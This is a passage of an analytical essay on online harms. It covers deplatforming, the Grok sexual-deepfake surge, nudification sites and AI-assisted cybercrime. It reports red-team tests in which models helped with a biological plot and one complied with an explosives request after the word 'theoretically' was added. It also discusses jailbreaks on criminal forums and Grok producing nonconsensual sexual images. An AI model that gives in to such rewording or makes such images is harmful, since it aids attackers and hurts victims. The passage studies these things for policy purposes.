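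The tone of The_Donald did get worse. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that an automated tool rated toxic rose by about 42%. The same individuals became more toxic, so the departure of milder members cannot fully explain the rise. The Incels community showed no significant change. Even on The_Donald, the total amount of toxic material probably fell, because members wrote fewer than half as many posts. The drop would be about a third if the same increase in toxicity applied to all posts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues leave open whether a smaller, angrier community does less harm.

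Shutting down a site achieved less when its users could easily move to similar ones. Parler, a fringe social network, was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used records of the online activity of 112,705 Americans and found that overall activity on fringe networks rose in those weeks, with Gab and Rumble among the sites that gained. Gab served the same purpose for Parler users with about the same effort, whereas Reddit users had no equivalent site to move to.

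The effect of a ban also depends on how committed the users are. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) found in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* that members of a banned conspiracy forum were much more likely than other banned users to rebuild their old circle of contacts on the site they moved to.

Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment campaigns, shows how much pressure a committed owner can withstand. In August 2022 a member made a false report that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian activist, who then campaigned for technology companies to drop the site. Cloudflare, which protected it from cyberattacks, did so on 3 September. Other firms followed, including several that run the internet's main links. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) calls this probably the most extensive industry effort of its kind.

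The first effect was publicity. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold and visits to its addresses doubled, a clear case of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The forum then went offline for about a week in September and another in October, while its members gathered on Telegram. The owner restored it both times, and the members returned. By the end of the year, posts, active users and visits had all fallen by about half.

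Vu and colleagues also report that 87% of casual members left but only half of the core. These percentages overstate the campaign's effect because they count everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of those people must have left long before 2022. The halving of daily activity is a more reliable figure, but it did not last. The forum regained its old level at some point before moving mainly to the dark web in mid-2023. About 1,500 newcomers joined after the disruption. Their posts were more than twice as toxic as before for a couple of weeks, then fell to the same level as everyone else's.

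Nobody knows whether the campaign protected anyone from harassment, which is the outcome that matters most for a forum like this. Vu and colleagues had no police reports or complaints to work from.

### Hiding content and recommending it

A ban removes content as well as making it harder to find. Reddit's quarantine, a milder sanction, comes closer to testing the effect of discoverability alone. A quarantined forum stays open but disappears from searches and recommendations, and visitors have to click through a warning.

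*Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025) examined how bans and quarantines affected a forum for people trying to leave the "manosphere", a set of anti-feminist movements that includes incels. After Reddit banned two manosphere forums, activity in the recovery forum rose 88% after one ban and 65% after the other, compared with the level predicted from its earlier trend and a set of comparison forums. The number of people arriving from manosphere forums rose by 95% and 23%, respectively. Quarantines had little effect.

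People who post in a recovery forum have not necessarily left the movement, and some of the newcomers may have been curious or looking for an argument, though Russo and colleagues found no rise in toxic posts. The contrast between the two sanctions still makes sense, because existing members already know where a quarantined forum is and need only one more click to reach it. Earlier research cited by Russo and colleagues found that quarantines modestly reduced recruitment but did not make existing members noticeably less toxic. British adverts aimed at people searching for booters also seem to have worked mainly on newcomers.

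Hiding individual posts may have even less effect on behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Filtering changed how much offensive content people saw but not how they behaved. Offensive posts on Nextdoor are very different from extremist content, but these are the only randomised trials here, and they are a reason not to treat lower exposure as proof of any other effect. Slow removal may not even lower exposure, according to *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025).

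Many people worry less about those who look for extremist content than about ordinary viewers whom YouTube's recommendations might lead down a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* by recording what 1,181 Americans watched, and what YouTube recommended to them, between July and December 2020. Only 6% watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent watching such channels. About 85% of views came from people who already subscribed to at least one of them.

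Chen and colleagues counted a rabbit hole only when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and did not already subscribe to a channel of that type. That happened to 3% of participants and in 0.01% of all video visits. Hostility towards women was a much better guide to who would watch extremist videos. Chen and colleagues took their measure of it from a 2018 survey that 851 of the participants had answered. Their model predicts that the least hostile people watch about five seconds of extremist videos a week and the most hostile watch 51 minutes.

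This is good evidence that chance discovery produced little of the viewing in 2020, but weaker evidence about how the audience first formed. A person needs to discover a channel only once, and after that every video counts as a subscriber's view. YouTube had also changed its recommendations in 2019, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible viewers may have found these channels before then. The 3% figure is not obviously small, either. Recommendations took 1% of participants to an extremist channel in this way within a few months, and 1% of American adults is more than two million people. But a sample of this size includes only about seven of the heaviest viewers, so their habits are a weak basis for general claims.

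### Evidence on violence

The best evidence on whether making extremist content harder to find affects violence comes from a German law. From January 2018, the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, exposed large social media companies to fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) found that tweets about refugees became 19% less toxic among the users who had been most toxic before the law.

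They then compared towns by how many residents followed the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany. If online hate contributes to attacks, the law should have reduced them more in towns where more people saw it. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell further in towns with more followers, by 1% for each standard deviation in followers per head (roughly, the gap between an average town and one well above average). Before the law, hate crimes had followed similar trends in towns with many and few followers, which makes it less likely that the difference reflects the end of the refugee crisis.

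The 1% effect is small, and a comparison between towns misses any effect the law had on all of them equally. In a separate comparison with a weighted mix of other countries, Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds a year. I trust that number less because countries define and record hate crime so differently.

The law's effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and social media users' attitudes to refugees did not improve. Jiménez Durán and colleagues conclude that the law made it harder for attackers to find each other and coordinate, but did not change their motive.

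If making extremist content harder to find reduces harm, moderation should have the least effect on people who plan alone. Reddit banned its Incels forum more than five months before a man who linked himself to the incel movement killed ten people with a van in Toronto in April 2018. We can't tell from one case whether the ban lowered the risk, but he did not need a large forum or anyone's help to carry out the attack.

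### What limits attacks

Most people who attack crowds use ordinary weapons. The US Secret Service studied 173 mass attacks that took place in public in the United States from 2016 to 2020, and about three-quarters involved guns. Knives and vehicles accounted for most of the rest. Only a minority of these attackers had an ideological motive, but the best-known attacks by lone extremists follow the same pattern. In Nice in 2016, one man killed 86 people with a lorry. In Norway in 2011, a far-right extremist spent months preparing a bomb that killed eight people, and on the same day killed 69 in a shooting.

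Millions of people can drive a lorry, and almost none of them use one to attack people. Lack of capability therefore cannot be the main thing preventing such attacks. They are rare because few people want to commit them and are willing to go through with it.

Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues nearly the opposite, that lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation has. He points out that anyone can want to cause mass harm, but doing so takes knowledge. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money and plenty of motivation but still failed often, because written instructions leave out much of what a practitioner knows. The subway attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than died in Nice.

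The two positions conflict only if both use "mass-casualty attack" to mean the same kind of attack. Klempner is writing about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. His claim is plausible for these, because someone who wants to kill thousands lacks the means, and stronger motivation would not help much. Biological weapons still need separate evidence. His claim is wrong for attacks with a vehicle or a gun, because someone who wants to kill strangers this week already has the means.

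The popularity of simple weapons should not reassure us either, because people choose among the weapons they think they can manage. Their choices reflect how hard other weapons are to use now, as well as their preferences. If a more destructive weapon became nearly as easy to use, some attackers would presumably switch to it. We cannot tell from past attacks how common this substitution would be.

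Klempner thinks AI is narrowing the gap. He says nearly half of lone attackers already consult bomb-making manuals or similar material but lack someone to tell them why an attempt went wrong, which an AI model may be able to do. He works for Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, and draws on tests it ran in February 2026. The testers posed as a lone individual and used ordinary conversation, with no technical tricks. In one 54-page session, a model helped with a biological plot from the first stage to the last. In another, a model refused a request about explosives and then complied when the tester added the word "theoretically".

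The tests are good evidence that safeguards in several leading models were weak against a patient user. They provide much less evidence about capability. Experts judged the answers dangerous and usable, but nobody measured whether a novice could act on them, or how much further a novice would get with these answers than with a search engine. Klempner describes striking failures but doesn't report how often they occurred, and he has a commercial interest in the problem.

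He also proposes that each time the effort of a plot doubles, roughly half of the would-be attackers drop out. He offers no data for this rule, but if it holds, convenience matters more than the rest of his argument suggests. Halving the effort would double the number of people who persist, which adds as many successful attacks as doubling each person's chance of success. A model that helps someone recover from failures makes that person both more likely to persist and more likely to succeed.

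The rule also weakens one of Klempner's arguments for safeguards on the leading companies' models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards, but he argues that switching to one would itself double the effort of an attack. That could be true of a plot that takes a weekend. If a plot takes 300 hours and switching takes ten, his rule implies that only about 3% of attackers would give up. To deter half of them, switching would have to take 300 hours too. His other argument, that open models are weakest on the hardest technical tasks, does not depend on the rule and is the stronger of the two for complex weapons.

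## Why did sexual deepfakes multiply years after the technology appeared?

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos that show a real person naked or in a sexual situation, usually without that person's consent. Most of the victims are women and girls, who can suffer severe distress, humiliation and harassment. Unlike complex weapons, sexual deepfakes now take almost no effort to make. The technology reached the public in 2017, but the largest known surge of public images came eight years later. Over those years the images became easier to make in stages, which gives a rough idea of how many more people take part in a harmful act as it gets easier.

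### From face-swaps to nudification sites

In late 2017, members of a Reddit forum were using AI software to put the faces of famous women onto the bodies of pornographic performers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces how the technology spread from there. The early software took a lot of technical expertise, and the results varied in quality. The forum still attracted more than 90,000 subscribers before Reddit banned it in February 2018. Many of its members moved to a new website, MrDeepfakes, where they shared videos and helped one another with the software.

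With DeepNude, a 2019 app, a user just had to supply a photo of a clothed woman to get a fake nude. The app did not work on men because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. It had more than 95,000 active users.

Later image models were much more realistic, and businesses built websites around them. Customers of these nudification sites upload an ordinary photo, perhaps from a school yearbook, and get a fake nude within minutes. Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, tracked 34 such services and counted more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. People could also download variants of open-weight image models. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), cited by Ding and colleagues, found almost 35,000 variants for making deepfakes, most of them sexual. Users still had to set up the software, but they didn't have to train the model themselves.

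| | What a user had to do | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swapping software, 2017 | Learn the software, gather images, train a model | Forum with 90,000 subscribers |
| DeepNude, 2019 | Install an app, supply a photo | 95,000 active users |
| Nudification sites, 2023 | Visit a website, upload a photo | 24 million visitors in a month |
| Grok on X, December 2025 | Write a reply | 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days |

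The last column mixes subscribers, visitors and images, so it cannot give a rate of growth. The models also became more capable over these years, and more convincing results may have attracted people who would not have bothered with crude ones. But anyone with an app could make fake nudes by 2019, and the biggest numbers came well after that.

### Four steps in one reply

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. X users can address Grok in a public conversation, and it replies there, with an image if they ask for one. A new image-editing feature launched on 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

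*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the older way of making and spreading a sexual deepfake into four steps. A person had to get a capable tool, find and upload a photo of the target, generate the fake in private, and then post it somewhere else. Grok reduced this process to a single public reply. The tool was already on the platform, the photo usually was too, and Grok's answer was a public post, so generating the image also distributed it.

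The older steps took time and gave people a chance to stop. Someone who had made an image in private still had to decide to publish it and find somewhere to do so. Grok removed that decision by posting the image under the victim's post, where her friends and followers would see it. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, reports that 95% of the posts addressing Grok in its sample were replies to other people.

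The method also became much easier to discover. Anyone reading a conversation that included a request to Grok could see what was possible and how to ask for it, whereas a customer of a nudification site leaves nothing for others to see. The videos of Kia and Hyundai thefts spread a technique in much the same way.

The risk of exposure, one kind of friction, increased because these requests appeared in public next to the user's account name. Users seem to have cared very little. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research organisation, examined the 20 most prolific accounts and found at least a rough location for 16 of them. Only six of the 20 had joined X in 2025, so most users had not created an account for the purpose and evidently did not expect to get into trouble.

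### The surge of January 2026

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the previous nine days and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many.

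To estimate how many of Grok's images were sexual, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model picked out images containing women, the other classified those as sexual or not, and journalists checked a selection by hand. Conger and colleagues concluded that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online abuse, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and, with the help of AI, classified 65% of them as sexualised. It then applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images. The two estimates are compatible because CCDH covered two more days, included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

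CCDH extrapolated its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children from the 101 such images in its sample. Even if it classified every image correctly, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error.

Neither definition depends on whether the person in the image was real or had consented, so the totals must include some invented people and some users who asked for edits of themselves. A large share of the requests were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that these cases were a minority, but nobody has counted them.

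Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, compared Grok with other websites over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She found that Grok posted about 6,700 suggestive or undressed images an hour, while the five other leading sites averaged 79 (*Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). If that average is for each site, as it seems to be, Grok produced about 17 times as many as all five together.

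This comparison covers only publicly visible images. Nudification services make images in private, possibly in very large numbers. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten leading sites had over 38 million visits in October 2026, or about 51,000 an hour. If traffic was similar in January and one visit in eight produced an image, those sites were making as many sexual images as Grok was posting. Grok clearly caused an enormous rise in public sexual deepfakes, but its share of all sexual deepfakes is unknown.

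### What changed at the same time

Grok is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on sexual deepfakes, but not a clean one, because several possible causes were present together. It was free and easy to use, its safeguards were weak, and its owner was publicising it to a huge audience and seemed to approve of what people were doing with it.

New capability is the easiest explanation to rule out, because people flocked to a version of the technology that could do less. Nudification sites had for years been making more explicit pictures than those Grok posted on X, and Grok's own app and website made more explicit pictures too.

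Publicity clearly mattered, because requests multiplied within days of Musk's post. But the nine-day comparison can't isolate the post's effect, since the new editing feature had arrived two days earlier. Some evidence suggests that the post increased the number of requests more than it changed what people asked for. AI Forensics found that 53% of about 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire, and six of those eight days came before the post. However, if the sample was proportional to the number of images produced each day, many of them will date from the last two days.

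Publicity and ease of use also multiply each other's effects, as in the simple model of misuse. If Musk had drawn attention to face-swapping software that took days to learn, people would hardly have made millions of images with it in nine days.

The effect of price is harder to see. Many nudification sites charge, whereas Grok on X was free until 9 January. Customers who pay also have to enter payment details and perhaps explain the charge to someone at home.

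Grok's safeguards were so weak that people could get what they wanted just by asking. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. CIR points out that rival image tools with basic filters have been "far less visibly abused", which suggests that even simple safeguards help. But the rivals don't publish their users' pictures, so abuse of those tools is harder to see. Ding and colleagues say reporters have also found people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to put women into bikinis.

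Musk and X also appeared to permit the images. Musk had treated them as a joke by posting one of himself, and Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* counted at least 30 celebratory posts about Grok that he published or reshared on 7 and 8 January. A 23-year-old student whose photo two strangers had altered told Bloomberg that X never answered her reports. When she reported another post by one of the two, X replied that the post broke no rules.

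On 3 January Musk warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Oh's count of 6,700 an hour came two days later. The warning, which nobody visibly enforced, seems to have done little, much like the West German helmet rules before riders could be fined.

### The paywall and the filter

X then made two changes within a week, which give a better chance of telling the causes apart. On 9 January it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced a filter for all users, including paying subscribers, to stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

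The paywall left the model as capable as before, so its effect should come mostly from friction. Conger and colleagues report that it significantly reduced the number of images. Verified users, most of whom pay, made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' sample before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If they had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. The true fall was probably different, since some people will have subscribed to keep using Grok and the public outcry may have frightened off some subscribers.

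A subscription costs roughly $8 a month, so price alone can't have kept most users out. Payment also makes people easier to identify. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, quotes the deepfake expert Henry Ajder, who doubts that this helps, because people can give false details or use temporary payment methods. He is right about determined abusers, but casual ones may not go to that trouble, which is roughly what CIR argues. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who had been targeted repeatedly, told Nolan that many of the accounts responsible were already verified, so the paywall didn't stop them.

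The share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around New Year to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. AI Forensics infers that X had introduced some safeguards, because a paywall would not obviously have that effect when subscribers could still ask for the same things. X did not announce the filter until 14 January, so it may have started filtering before the announcement. Users may also have become more careful once several governments had opened investigations.

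Together, a 78% fall in images and a drop in the minimal-attire share from 53% to 10% would mean about 96% fewer minimal-attire images from Grok's account on X. This estimate is rough because it depends on the assumption about subscribers.

It also leaves out any users who moved from X to Grok's own app or website, where neither measure applied in January. CIR found that the website did not ask visitors to log in. When AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and some of it depicted people who appeared to be children. Nobody seems to have counted how many people moved from X. Those who did could get a more explicit picture, but they had to post it themselves, so even if everyone had moved, one of the four steps would have been restored.

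### Grok after the restrictions

The best later figures come from Fontana and colleagues, who collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had produced an image that they could still retrieve in 50,041 of these. They used an AI model to flag 2,643 of those conversations, and one person reviewed every flagged case. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05% of the 50,041, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. The share falls to 2.94% if we leave out 57 users who presented themselves as the person in the photo.

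AI Forensics' figures are better evidence of a decline in the sexual share of Grok's images than a comparison of CCDH's 65% with Fontana and colleagues' 3%, because AI Forensics used the same measure before and after the restrictions. The other two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how far the share fell. CCDH judged images only by how they looked, so a picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit counted. Fontana and colleagues counted conversations instead of images, and included only those with a real person, an explicit request and a compliant answer. They also have no data from before the restrictions.

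Missing images could also have lowered the 3% figure. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve images from another 1,436 conversations, in some cases perhaps because X or the user had removed them. If all of those had been abusive, the rate would be 5.8%.

Even 3% is a lot for a feature that was supposed to refuse such requests. The abuse continued throughout the five weeks rather than coming in a single burst. Three-quarters of the cases involved at least two kinds of alteration, and many combined changes to clothing, pose or background that could each look harmless. A keyword filter will miss many of these. Conger and colleagues had already noticed in January that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

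A small number of people accounted for much of what remained. Of the 839 users responsible, 170 made more than one request, and these 170 produced 56% of the cases. The nine most active users produced 20%. Similarly, after police seized booters, casual visitors left and a few heavy users stayed. But CIR had found prolific accounts behind a substantial part of the abuse on 7 January, when anyone could still use Grok for free, so the paywall may not have caused the concentration there.

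The targets were not mainly celebrities. Fontana and colleagues' AI model classed 23% of them as private individuals, though it was right about a person's public role only 52% of the time. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women or girls. Making a sexual deepfake of a classmate or colleague used to take skill or patience, and deepfakes of public figures drew larger audiences. When making one takes seconds, a grudge or a bad joke may be enough to motivate someone.

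### The closure of MrDeepfakes

The restrictions on Grok seem to have reduced abuse on X, but a law and the closure of a large site did not reduce it elsewhere. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including fakes, without consent. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down, citing the loss of a service provider. At its peak in 2023, the site hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people.

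Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other forums: 4chan, a large anonymous message board, and two they left unnamed to avoid advertising them. They compared the number of posts in the sections for sexual deepfakes with a weighted mix of each forum's other sections, mostly pornographic ones. After the two events, the deepfake section on one unnamed forum had 737 more posts a week than expected, and the section for AI-generated images on the other had 103 more. The 4chan section where people ask for sexual images had 3,294 more. In a sample of 1,000 threads there, 86% began with a request for a fake of a real person, often a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

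Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites. Part of that conclusion is well supported, because activity on these forums certainly did not fall. But people leaving MrDeepfakes can explain only a little of the increase. The site had received about 49,000 posts in roughly seven years, or well under 200 a week, so its members would have had to become several times as active to account for the rise on the first forum alone.

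The timing does not fit very well either. Posts on that forum began to climb in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. A British deadline for websites to assess illegal content also fell in mid-March, but it gave users no obvious reason to post more. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, which makes its trend harder to judge. On the second forum, two other sections that contain fakes showed no significant change.

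A simpler explanation is that AI tools were improving and more people were trying them. Ordinary pornographic sections would not show that trend, so comparing them with the deepfake sections would make the trend look like an effect of the law. Whatever caused the increase, neither event made fakes much harder to get. The two unnamed forums were still open, and each had more than five times as many contributors as MrDeepfakes. Users could easily switch to them, just as British car thieves could still steal older cars when only new ones had steering locks.

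The law had not yet had much chance to work. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence of removals on the forums, but the data end in September 2025, and platforms did not have to remove reported images within 48 hours until May 2026. Their study is good evidence that determined users can ignore a distant threat of punishment. The people on these forums had already gone looking for deepfakes, whereas many of Grok's users had come to X for something else.

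### App stores, search engines and payment firms

Unlike X, most nudification services have no audience of their own, so they rely on larger companies to send them customers, as Ding and colleagues describe. Oh ran 6,000 Google searches covering 100 public figures. When a search paired a name with the word for sexual deepfakes, the first page included a site hosting them more than 99% of the time. In another audit, every search for undressing tools on Google, Yahoo and Bing led to at least one within the first 20 results.

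Advertising may do more to create new abusers, because it reaches people who were not looking for nudification services. Journalists have documented thousands of adverts for them on Instagram. App stores add a search function, one-tap installation and some appearance of approval. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, but many of the apps are probably also ordinary photo editors, in which case that number greatly overstates the abuse. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

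Other firms keep the sites running or make them easier to pay. Indicator, a publication about online deception, audited 85 nudification sites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that visitors could sign in to 53 with a Google account. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to stop serving the sellers. The booter that lost nearly nine-tenths of its PayPal customers is a reason to think this could work, but sellers can turn to cryptocurrency. Ding and colleagues do not measure the effect of removing any of these services.

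Committed users also find ways round such measures. After a large site for sharing AI models banned those depicting real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site. Re-uploading makes the models harder to eliminate, but it is little evidence of how bans affect casual customers who arrive through adverts. Laws have mostly targeted individuals so far. Only five of the 63 American state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed explicitly cover technology companies.

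From 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. NewsIreland.EU reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still reachable from the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools, which could make the tools harder to find even if the sites stay up. The ten sites received more than six million visits from the EU in October, so any effect on casual users should show up in their traffic.

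## Is AI-assisted cybercrime limited by skill or by effort?

Anyone can now make a sexual deepfake in seconds, but hacking is still seen as expert work. If most people stay out of cybercrime because they lack the skill, AI models that write code and explain mistakes should bring in many newcomers. But if criminals can already buy or copy the skill they need, these models should matter mostly where they save labour.

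Many attacks on computers depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Software companies issue patches to fix vulnerabilities, but computer owners can take months to install them.

### Attackers who avoid work

Attackers use only a small share of known vulnerabilities, though security advice often assumes they will eventually use every serious one they can. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite evidence that web attacks used only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. They argue that building a new exploit takes a lot of work, so attackers keep using the old one for as long as it earns enough.

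The theory covers attackers who go after large numbers of low-value targets, but not spies and other specialists who tailor an attack to one valuable victim.

Suppose that there are N machines to attack and that an attacker's current exploits work on a share θ₁ of them. A new exploit would raise the share to θ₂ and cost C to develop. Each compromised machine brings in revenue r, owners patch at rate λ, and the attacker discounts future income at rate δ. According to Allodi and colleagues, the attacker will put off the new exploit if

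C / (rN) > (θ₂ − θ₁) × δ / (λ + δ)

The left side is the cost of the exploit relative to what the attacker could earn from all the machines together. The right side is the extra share of machines the exploit would give access to, reduced to account for patching. If two vulnerabilities affect the same version of the same program, they give access to the same machines, so θ₂ equals θ₁, the right side is zero, and the attacker has no reason to pay for a second exploit. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use one exploit per version of a program, prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones.

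Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on two million attack signatures, the traces by which security software recognises an attack. Symantec, a security company, had collected the signatures from more than a million computers over up to three years. The researchers paired successive attacks on similar machines and measured the time between them. Pairs that attacked the same vulnerability twice were the most common for every type of software. The later attack became more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one only after about 800 days. Attacks on two vulnerabilities in the same version were rarest for browser plug-ins, as predicted, but the results for servers were mixed.

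*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier analysis of Symantec's data, found that when new exploits arrived depended on how often a program was updated, not on when its vulnerabilities became known. One would expect this if attackers do new work only when an update forces them to.

Both studies may overstate how long attackers keep using old exploits, because security software records only the attacks it recognises. The data are also from 2013 or earlier. Still, only a very large number of unrecognised attacks would overturn the finding of a delay of more than two years.

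The cost C includes both skill and effort, since developing an exploit takes expertise as well as time. But most mass attackers buy or rent exploits from a shared underground supply instead of developing their own, much as a teenager can rent a denial-of-service attack from a booter. A shortage of skill therefore does little to limit how many people can use exploits, though it does limit how many new ones come onto the market.

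### The first reported cases of AI misuse

Early misuse of generative AI also took little skill. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu et al., 2024) collected 191 cases from news reports, blogs and social media between January 2023 and March 2024. Most involved features that anyone with minimal technical expertise could use. The most common tactics were faking a person's likeness and fabricating evidence, usually to sway opinion, commit fraud or make money. Attacks on AI systems themselves were mostly demonstrations by researchers.

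These cases are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse was. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that covert operations and less noticeable harms may be missing. A fake recording of a politician makes news because people can hear it, whereas the victim of a computer intrusion usually can't tell whether the intruder used a chatbot. The cases show that people without much skill found many harmful uses for the AI models of 2023, but not whether more skilled criminals were quietly using the same models.

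### What happened on criminal forums

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) examined what criminals themselves were doing. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for AI-related terms, and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025.

Hughes and colleagues used software to sort the threads into topics, then read 3,203 of them closely. Of these, 300 came from a random sample, 300 came from a sample spread across topics, and 2,603 were selected by an AI model because they seemed to concern AI-assisted coding or hacking. About 80% of the model's selections were relevant, but it almost always put them in the wrong category. The researchers warn that these selections would have been seriously misleading on their own, because they made AI-assisted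 coding look far more common than it was. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

Forum members were very interested in AI, but it did little for novices. From 2023, sellers advertised chatbots that would supposedly help with any crime. Most discussion of them was about getting free access, and Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of a beginner successfully using one to learn or to build a working tool. People who appeared to be the developers of one well-known criminal chatbot admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions, and complained that the press had made it sound more dangerous.

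People who could already program got more out of AI. They used it much as other programmers do, to save time on routine code, and often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Several warned that a user without basic knowledge can't tell which part of a program has failed or what to ask the model to fix. For tasks specific to cybercrime, most people still relied on ready-made scripts, which they could buy, or get for free once the scripts had become less effective.

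Forum members adopted AI mainly for bulk, low-profit schemes that were already heavily automated. They used it to fill websites with text that would attract advertising money, to run social media bots and to keep up conversations in romance scams. Selling AI-written e-books was a typical business, and such schemes often earned only a few hundred dollars a week. Even these took a fair amount of human work, because search engines and social networks penalise content that looks automated.

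Lower effort also brought in less money than one might expect, because effort fell for everyone. As more people entered the same markets, each page or conversation earned less. Romance scammers complained that potential victims had become more suspicious and that some now preferred to talk to a chatbot. The simple model of misuse leaves out that p can also fall when c falls for everybody at once and the number of victims stays the same.

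A later sample, running to July 2026, shows wider use but no boom. From January, forum members took up Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They still used it mostly for ordinary programming, and beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Members used AI agents mostly for dull administrative work and bots.

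The evidence fits neither side of the argument well. AI did not turn novices into skilled hackers, which gives little support to the fear that capability would suddenly spread. But it also made learning easier, as a tutor that was always available, and no wave of new criminals followed. This is probably because a ready-made script was already less trouble than a chatbot. A beginner can use a script without understanding it, but has to find out why AI-written code doesn't work. Many beginners also valued the company of other hackers, which a chatbot could not replace.

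The forums provide better evidence on the effect of safeguards. By late 2024, jailbreaks for mainstream models had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Open-weight models didn't have this problem, but forum members found them slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards added enough friction to hold back large-scale misuse, though a determined person could get past them.

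Forum posts may miss successful AI-assisted hacking, because someone with a profitable new method has good reason to keep quiet about it and the archive does not cover private groups. Hughes and colleagues reply that cybercriminals normally sell their tools and guides, so a real breakthrough should have created a visible market. Their argument is reasonable, but they don't apply it consistently. When discussion of AI-written articles declined, they took it as a sign that the method had started to work and people no longer needed advice. In that case, though, people had first reported successes, which they never did with AI-assisted hacking. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for the open forums, but weak for organised gangs and government hackers.

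### Reports that the barriers have fallen

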